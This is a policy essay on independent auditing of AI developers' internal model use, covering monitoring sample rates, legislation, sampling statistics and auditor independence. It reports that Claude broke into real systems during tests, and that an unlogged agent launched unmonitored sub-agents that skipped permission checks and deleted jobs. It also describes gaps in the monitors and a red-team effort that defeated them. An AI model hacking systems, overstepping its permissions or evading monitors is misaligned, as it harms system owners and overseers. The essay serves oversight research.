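Anthropic has published the most detail about what happens to its logs. It runs "offline monitors", in which a Claude model reads records of internal use afterwards. The table shows the share of each kind of use that the monitors read, according to rud.is's account of the August risk report, which covers the period up to mid-July 2026.

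| Internal use | Share the monitors read |
|---|---|
| The model's written reasoning in the most common agent software | All |
| Other written reasoning where the model used tools, such as running a program | 5% |
| Actions with serious effects, in the most common coding software | 25% |
| Other use where the model used tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, and not consistently |

A second stage removes false alarms. Anthropic's own researchers then read about 50 agent records a week by hand.

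At the lower rates, the monitor could easily miss repeated misuse. If an employee made 100 improper requests in the 0.2 per cent category, and the monitor sampled each one independently, it would have an 18 per cent chance of reading at least one. In the last category the chance would be 2 per cent. According to rud.is, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misbehaving models all happened in the 0.2 per cent category. By the end of August the company said it had extended monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use.

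Some AI use leaves no record. In one case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers that held very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were also unmonitored. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted many other jobs. The company thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record. Anthropic reports that its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive computers. In an audit, unrecorded sessions would be exclusions.

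A record can also be useful years after a safeguard fails, if the company keeps it. Anthropic had meant the setting that turned off the biological filters for contractors only for internal use. The setting also stopped the system from logging which conversations the filters would have flagged. But Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it later ran a new classifier over them. The classifier flagged 62 transcripts that were not part of deliberate testing, and the company found no worrying misuse in them.

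Anthropic's search for hacking incidents shows that a company can overlook part of its own records. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched its past test runs and reported three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. It later said the search had missed a set of transcripts, which it found in August while collecting records requested by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

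OpenAI has described its controls in less detail. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that automated monitors should alert the company's safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If those teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or test. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI has also introduced Control Room, a system that tracks the computing jobs models run inside the company and can stop them quickly.

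These systems mainly monitor for models that misbehave. Software that detects an agent escaping from its test environment may not flag an employee who asks a well-behaved model to do something improper. The agent's records could also help catch that employee, but only if someone searches them for improper requests.

### Outside checks so far

METR has examined internal use more extensively than any other outsider. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they use those models. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the exercise as a pilot. The pilot covered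 four weeks and examined the danger from agents, not staff.

A METR employee also spent three weeks, with Anthropic's permission, trying to defeat part of the company's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This is the best evidence that the monitoring works differently in practice than on paper. Anthropic admits that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, but describes them only in an unpublished version of its report.

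A company's rules may allow outside review that never happens. Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a section on external review of its risk reports. Thezvi notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have asked for a review of the August report but did not.

Freedman and Hadfield argue that no independent institution would have found the summer's incidents if the companies had kept quiet. This is slightly overstated for OpenAI's, since Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity. The argument is stronger for misuse that stays inside a company, because there is no outside victim to notice it.

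### What the law asks about internal use

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both explicitly cover internal use. According to Kwon and Casper, who compared the rules as they stood in January 2026, both require a developer to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from its internal use and to review its safety framework every year. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law provides for independent verification of the reports or requires developers to hand over the underlying evaluation data.

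Both laws apply to models that a company uses "extensively" inside its own organisation, but neither defines the word. New York requires developers to register, so the state knows which companies to ask but not which internal models they have. Of the two states, only California protects employees who report problems. Since the summaries deal with catastrophic risk, an employee who used a model to snoop on an acquaintance would probably not appear in them.

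In the European Union, the AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those built and used only for scientific research. A model that helps train its successor could arguably be either. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a report on each model that describes how the developer has used it, including to develop or test other models. The detailed report is due when the developer puts the model on the market, so for a purely internal model the main document is a general safety framework. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what the reports must contain about internal use.

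The AI Act gives the European Commission some power to obtain records. Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider of a general-purpose model is complying, and under Article 92 it can evaluate the model. It could perhaps use Article 91 to ask for logs, but it would be investigating whether the company had met its duties under the Act, rather than exercising a routine right to choose staff sessions at random. It is also uncertain how far these powers cover a model that never goes on the market.

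The United States has no equivalent federal law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Models that are never released would not trigger this access, and access to a model does not show what staff have done with it.

The government has still influenced who can use particular models. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos and Fable 5, and that the company withdrew both models. Investors and executives quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) wanted clear rules rather than such case-by-case decisions.

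The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, would come closer to giving regulators an auditor's powers, because they could demand a company's code, data and model weights. But Kwon and Casper found that regulators could enforce it only when a company releases a system. Regulators would also have to know which company to investigate, and outsiders can't see that a purely internal model exists. A more recent proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would license independent organisations to check companies' safety frameworks.

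Neither these laws nor the voluntary framework lets an outside body sample a developer's internal sessions the way TIGTA samples tax files. Individual politicians can only ask for information. US Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic in August about its hacking incidents, and a follow-up letter from his office listed the questions the company had not fully answered. These included which models and dates its review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether the three incidents it had reported were the only ones. They were not, since Anthropic found a fourth while gathering records for METR.

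## Whether file sampling would work for AI developers

If a law let an outside body sample a developer's internal sessions, the body would first have to decide what to sample. A police request for phone data has its own file because an officer had to ask permission and give a reason. An engineer at an AI company usually opens a model and starts typing without doing either.

### What to count as a file

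A single prompt, meaning one instruction to a model, is easy to count, but a reader often learns little from it. "Now do the same for the second address" may be harmless or criminal, depending on what came before. A whole conversation, or session, usually provides enough context.

Sessions work less well as files when agents do the work. One request may start an agent that runs for hours, launches other agents and leaves thousands of records in several systems. A single record might show a program copying a folder, but not who wanted it copied or why. For agents, the file should therefore be the whole task, from the employee's instruction to everything the agents did to carry it out. The company would have to label each record with its task when the record is created, because linking records to tasks later is difficult.

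A grant of access, such as a decision to let someone use a model without safeguards, is the closest thing to a warrant. Someone requests it, someone approves it, and a well-run company records the reason. There are few enough grants for an auditor to check them all. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors have each kind of access, including access to the weights of retired models. If a company reported that 340 people had access to unfiltered models and the auditor could find only 290 grants, 50 people would have access without a recorded grant.

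The auditor needs the grants to see who should have had access, and the sessions or tasks to see what they did with it. Judging that use also requires written rules about what staff may use the models for. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose which internal uses they prohibit, such as unsupervised access to customer data. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, proposes that any single national AI project should have a formal rule against using its systems for the political gain of a person or party. Without such rules, an auditor could object only to crimes and breaches of contract. The company could also make staff type a one-line reason before using the riskiest models, so that the auditor could compare it with the session.

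### The developer's own logs

The developer writes and stores the logs that an auditor would sample from, and it can delete them. Some internal use leaves no record at all. Phone companies keep a second list of police requests, but no outside company keeps one of a developer's internal use.

The nearest substitute is a record of computing power, which data centres meter and cloud providers bill for. An auditor could compare this record with the logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this compute accounting and considers it technically hard to do well. Even a rough version would be useful. Suppose the metered computing power implies that internal models produced 1,000 billion words last year, and the logs contain 970 billion. The auditor can then ask which machines produced the missing 3 per cent or so. This could expose a whole team working outside the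 logs, but it would not reveal a few dozen missing sessions or an employee running the model at home from copied weights.

### What developers would want to leave out

When abuse is rare, excluding even a tiny share of sessions from sampling could hide all of it. If 40 of a company's 50 million yearly sessions are abusive, leaving out one session in 1,000 removes 50,000 sessions, which could include all 40.

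Trade secrets are a weak reason for an exclusion, since companies already show them to financial auditors and possible buyers under strict terms. Security work is harder to audit because staff who test a company's defences produce sessions that look like attacks. The auditor needs a list of authorised tests, which the company must write before the tests take place so that anyone caught can't falsely claim to have been testing. Some sessions also contain dangerous findings, such as the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December. For those, an auditor could check who opened the session and on whose authority, without reading the findings.

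Government projects may be classified, and the auditor may lack the clearance to review them. The agency's inspector general could look at the work, but would be reviewing the agency rather than the developer. Both might miss an employee of the developer who used the same access for private ends. A second, cleared body would have to sample the sessions from classified projects and report its counts to the auditor.

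There is no comparable reason to exclude executives. Their sessions will contain legal advice and merger plans, which is a reason to choose the reader carefully. But executives can decide who gets access and what the company logs. Forethought describes a future in which AI systems have replaced most of a company's researchers, so an executive could tell those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next model without needing any human colleague to agree. That is speculative, but including executives would take little time. If 20 executives had a total of 10,000 sessions a year, one person could read a fifth of them in about two months.

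Denmark's rule that the auditor must verify a reason for omitting material before accepting it would work for all of these cases, provided that the verifier has the right clearance.

### Fifty million sessions

The invented company has 50 million sessions a year. In 40 of them, an employee did something plainly improper, such as using an unfiltered model to break into a former partner's email. An auditor draws 5,000 sessions at random and spends ten minutes on each, which takes one person about five months. The chance that the sample includes any of the 40 is 0.4 per cent.

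For a 95 per cent chance of finding an abusive session, the auditor would have to read about 3.6 million sessions, which would take 300 people a year. Finding no abuse in a sample of 5,000 would prove little, because by the rule of three up to 0.06 per cent of all sessions, or 30,000, could still be abusive.

Auditors are much more likely to find abuse if they first separate out the riskier sessions, using features that the logs already record. These might be sessions that use unfiltered models, use unreleased models that are good at hacking, or match no current project. Suppose this group has 100,000 sessions, including 30 of the 40 abusive ones. If the auditor draws all 5,000 sessions in the sample from this group, each abusive session in it has a 95 per cent chance of being missed. The chance of missing all 30 is 0.95^30, or about 21 per cent, so the auditor has about a 79 per cent chance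 of finding at least one for the same amount of reading.

That result depends on a good guess about where the abuse is. If only three of the 40 were in the risky group, the chance would fall to 14 per cent.

The chance of finding abuse also depends on whether the auditor samples individual sessions or employees. Suppose four people were responsible for the 30 abusive sessions, in a company whose 5,000 staff average 20 risky sessions each. An auditor who picked 250 employees and read all their risky sessions would again read about 5,000, but would have only a 19 per cent chance of picking any of the four. It is better to sample individual sessions and, after finding an abusive one, read everything else that person did.

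A random sample of all sessions is still good for measuring common faults. If staff ignored the rule about giving a reason in 3 per cent of sessions, 5,000 random sessions would measure that rate to within half a percentage point. A random sample can also test the sorting. If 1 per cent of the ordinary sessions really belonged in the risky group, 1,000 random ordinary sessions would contain about ten of them, and the auditor could correct the sorting rule. Reading 4,000 risky sessions and 1,000 ordinary ones is therefore a sensible split. It lowers the chance of finding abuse from 79 to 71 per cent but lets the auditor notice if the guess was wrong.

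### Who could judge a session

A police inspector can learn to read a request for phone data fairly quickly, but judging whether an engineer had a good reason to ask a model for a working software attack takes knowledge of both the field and the company's projects. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that few people have both the technical and governance skills, and that AI companies often hire them away with lucrative offers. Miles Brundage, who founded the institute, AVERI, suggests teams that mix people from audit firms, security testers, AI safety non-profits and universities.

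Readers could also ask the employee or a colleague about an unclear session, as inspectors of police records do. Readers would have to avoid judging their own former work. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes AB 1405, a law that bars an audit firm from assigning anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months. The law applies to audits of compliance with state law, and anyone who offers them must register from 2029, but it doesn't require developers to have such an audit.

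### Letting an AI model read the logs

Software can read every session, which would be the best way to find rare abuse if it were accurate enough. Suppose a model reads all 50 million sessions, recognises 80 per cent of the abusive ones and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag 32 of the 40 abusive sessions and about 50,000 others. Four people could read all the flagged sessions in a year. The 5,000 risky sessions, by comparison, would contain only one or two abusive ones on average.

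The case for full automated review is therefore strong, but it depends on the error rates. If the model wrongly flagged one sound session in 100, checking the flagged sessions would occupy more than 40 people. If it recognised only a tenth of the abuse, most of that work would be wasted.

The number of alerts to review may be manageable. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of sessions in five months, and that many of those alerts came from deliberate tests. OpenAI found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is encouraging, but it tests the monitor only on incidents that someone had already noticed. The monitor also looks for misbehaving models, and employees misusing a well-behaved model might be harder to spot.

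The developer also has a conflict of interest if its own model reads the logs. The developer writes the instructions and decides how suspicious a session must be to trigger an alert, so it could reduce the number of embarrassing findings without falsifying anything. Employees have access to the same model and could try different wordings until one passed. Forethought raises the more extreme possibility that, if one project were far ahead of all others, the AI systems auditing it might have hidden loyalties that outsiders lacked the techniques to detect.

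An outside auditor could use a different model and write its own instructions. Sending the logs to a rival developer's model would expose trade secrets, but the auditor could run a model with downloadable weights on an isolated machine at the company. Such a model might be somewhat weaker, and somebody would still have to measure its mistakes.

People can measure them by rereading a random sample of what the model flagged and another of what it passed. Suppose the model reads the 100,000 risky sessions, looking for any breach of the company's rules:

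| Model's verdict | Sessions | People reread | Breaches they found | Estimated breaches in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 500 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Passed | 98,000 | 1,500 | 15 | 980 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 315 | 2,180 |

The model caught only about 55 per cent of the estimated 2,180 breaches, though the sample leaves some uncertainty and the true share is probably between 40 and 70 per cent. Of its 2,000 alerts, 800 were false, and it missed 980 real breaches. Its count is close to the estimated total only because these two errors nearly cancel out. The people rereading the sessions should not know the model's verdict, because they might defer to it. The auditor should draw the sample, for the same reasons as in any other audit.

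This works for breaches that are fairly common. But if the model passed ten seriously abusive sessions, 1,500 random rereadings of the passed group would have only a 14 per cent chance of including one. To measure how well the model finds rare abuse, the auditor could secretly plant invented abusive sessions in the logs. If the model flagged 240 of 300, it would be catching about 80 per cent of that kind of abuse, give or take five percentage points. The test would not show how well the model catches methods that the auditor did not think of, and employees may think of some.

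### Who should learn the results

Brundage and colleagues would give full audit reports to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, but only a summary or redacted version to the public. Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators in confidence about their defences against insiders, because the details could help a malicious employee.

That is a good reason to hide which features put a session in the risky group, but not to hide the counts. A company could publish that it had 50 million sessions, left out 20,000, sorted 100,000 as risky, read 5,000 and found three abusive ones. An employee planning abuse would learn nothing useful from these figures except that somebody was reading sessions. California and New York already require confidential summaries of internal risks every quarter, and the same figures could be sent to the state with them.

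The board should see the findings first, since it can act on them fastest. But a board that depends on the chief executive may do little about a finding that concerns the chief executive, so a regulator should also receive the full report without having to ask. The company should also tell anyone whose accounts an employee attacked. A police force may have to keep information from a suspect to protect an investigation, but a developer rarely has a comparable reason for secrecy.

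### Proposals for auditing developers

Most published proposals for overseeing AI developers concern the safety of models, and reading records of how staff use those models would be a small part of the overseer's work. The proposals differ in what an overseer could examine, how independent it would be and what information it could see.

Schuett (2024) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* for an audit team that reports to the board and is separate from senior management, as many listed companies already have. Stix and colleagues propose two new bodies inside each developer, an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team. Brundage and colleagues, whose paper appeared with AVERI's launch, want outside auditors. Charnock and colleagues focus on what developers should disclose.

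| Proposal | What it covers | Independence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit function | Risk management, including access controls and logging | Company staff or contractors who report to the board | In principle everything, including logs |
| Internal deployment board and team | Decisions to use models internally, and staff compliance with usage rules | Separate bodies, but inside the company | Technical monitoring and human review |
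| Outside audits | Safety and security across the whole company, including internal use | Outside organisation, with stricter rules at higher levels of assurance | From interviews and documents up to continuous access |
| Disclosure | Models' abilities and uses, safeguards and numbers of staff with access | The developer reports on itself | Summaries for the public, details for regulators and trusted outsiders |

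An internal audit team could start sampling sessions next month without any new law. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* notes that audits of a company's systems can test whether logging captures the interactions that matter. It suggests combining an internal chief auditor with outside specialists, which exposes the most sensitive material to fewer people than full outsourcing would. But *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) objects that internal audits are not independent and depend on the company's goodwill. Schuett accepts that senior management can capture an internal audit team, and adds that the team's value depends on how well its members spot ineffective practices.

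The internal deployment bodies would help with the rules by deciding who may use which models and under what conditions. They should not be the only auditors of those decisions. US Justice Department lawyers had a similar conflict of interest when they judged how serious errors were in surveillance applications that their own office had drafted.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, so they would not notice that a set of logs was missing. At the second, they spend months examining samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions and past incidents. They still cannot detect problems in parts of the company they did not sample, and they assume that what they did sample is representative. Drawing the files at random would replace that assumption with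 a margin of error, at least for the files on the list they were drawn from. The third and fourth levels add continuous access and short-notice inspections, and are meant to catch deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues, writing in January 2026, thought neither was feasible at the time.

AI developers have since moved towards outside auditing. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes an accord that Donald Trump and executives of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on 29 September. Each company is to have internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the reports. The accord is voluntary, provides no penalties and does not name the auditors. Its controls concern what models can do and whether they behave as intended, so a company could comply without anyone reading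 any employee's sessions.

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the mandatory audits in the FRONTIER Act, though not the whole bill. These audits, too, would examine a developer's safety protocols, but staff can ignore even an excellent protocol.

Some proposals would put outsiders inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to embed independent evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California's governor asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require this. An embedded evaluator would see how the company works in practice, and could notice a new computer system before it appeared in any list. But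 a company that had invited an evaluator in voluntarily might be able to make them leave.

None of these arrangements is an ombudsman, who would have a public budget, a legal right to enter and choose files, and a duty to report to a legislature. An ombudsman for internal access could inspect every large developer by the same standard, so the public could compare their error rates. The office would struggle to recruit on government salaries, because qualified people could earn far more at the companies they inspected. It might begin by checking grants of access and the completeness of logs, which takes less technical knowledge, and hire specialists to check the sessions.

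### Who pays the auditor

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl compares AI auditors with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Scholl expects AI auditors to compete in the same way, by offering speed and low cost, even if they have government licences, because the rating agencies had those too.

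A sample count leaves an auditor less room to please a client than a general rating does, if a published program picks the files and a second reader checks some of the judgements. The auditor would still be under pressure to interpret unclear sessions generously. The remedy with the best evidence comes from Gujarat, where auditors reported more truthfully once a central fund paid them and factories were assigned to them at random. Brundage and colleagues would require outside funding only at their third level, but a levy on all large developers could fund random assignment at any level.

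### Developers' objections

**Confidentiality.** Session logs may reveal a research plan more fully than any formal document, because engineers explain to the model what they are trying to do. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the "clean team" that companies use to protect their secrets when they merge. Its members read the secrets in a closed environment and take no part in decisions where the knowledge would give them an unfair advantage. An auditor of sessions could work on the company's premises and take away only counts and short descriptions of breaches.

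**Security.** Every auditor is another insider whom a foreign service could recruit or a criminal could hack. Contractors have already reached an unreleased Anthropic model through a vendor's system. This is a serious objection to giving auditors wide access, but they can read sessions without access to the model or its weights. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* lists further precautions, including limits on how long auditors have access and how much they can read at once. The company should log what the auditors open, and someone else should sample those logs. Some risk would remain, so very few people should read the most dangerous material.

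**Cost.** Reading 5,000 sessions a year would take about 830 hours and cost about $170,000 at an illustrative rate of $200 an hour. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at their lowest level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million a year at the highest two. Much of the cost of sampling would come before any reading starts, from storing logs for longer and linking agents' actions to the people who requested them. But a developer needs most of that anyway to investigate its own accidents.

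**Staff privacy.** People ask chatbots about their health and marriages, sometimes at work. An auditor could leave ordinary use of public models alone and concentrate on access that outsiders lack. Readers could see a code instead of a name until they found a probable breach, and the company could promise not to use the audit to measure performance. Safety researchers need particular protection because their job includes prompting models for harmful output. If they had to explain every test afterward, they might run fewer tests, much as FBI staff reportedly avoided some searches.

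One objection that Charnock and colleagues do not claim to remove is that an outsider may find a developer's internal practices alarming, and the company's reputation may suffer. They reply that a developer is better off finding a problem before it becomes an incident. That is usually true for the company as a whole, though not for the manager responsible for the problem.

### Whether whistleblowers would do better

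Whistleblowers gave Denmark's oversight board material that years of audits had not produced. An employee can know about a system that has no logs, hear an executive explain the real purpose of a project, or recognise that a plausible reason is false. Whistleblowers also require few resources, and they can report the abuses of power that matter most, which might involve only a few sessions by a few senior people.

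But employees have to trust the protection they get. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies said their policies protect people who report concerns in good faith. AIWI, which campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, points out that a company can publish a poor policy. It also wants figures on outcomes, such as whether people who reported concerns were satisfied and whether they suffered retaliation.

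A dispute at OpenAI in October suggests that some employees might not contact an auditor even if the law allowed it. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it is committed to working with such evaluators. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

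Whistleblowing also depends on someone having seen the misuse. If an engineer misuses a model alone at night, only the log records it, and as agents take over more work there may be fewer colleagues to notice a wider abuse. Tips and samples therefore catch different people. Schuett suggests that the internal audit team could be the contact point for whistleblowers, which would let it use a tip to choose which files to audit. An employee with a tip about the board or the chief executive would need to take it to someone outside the company.
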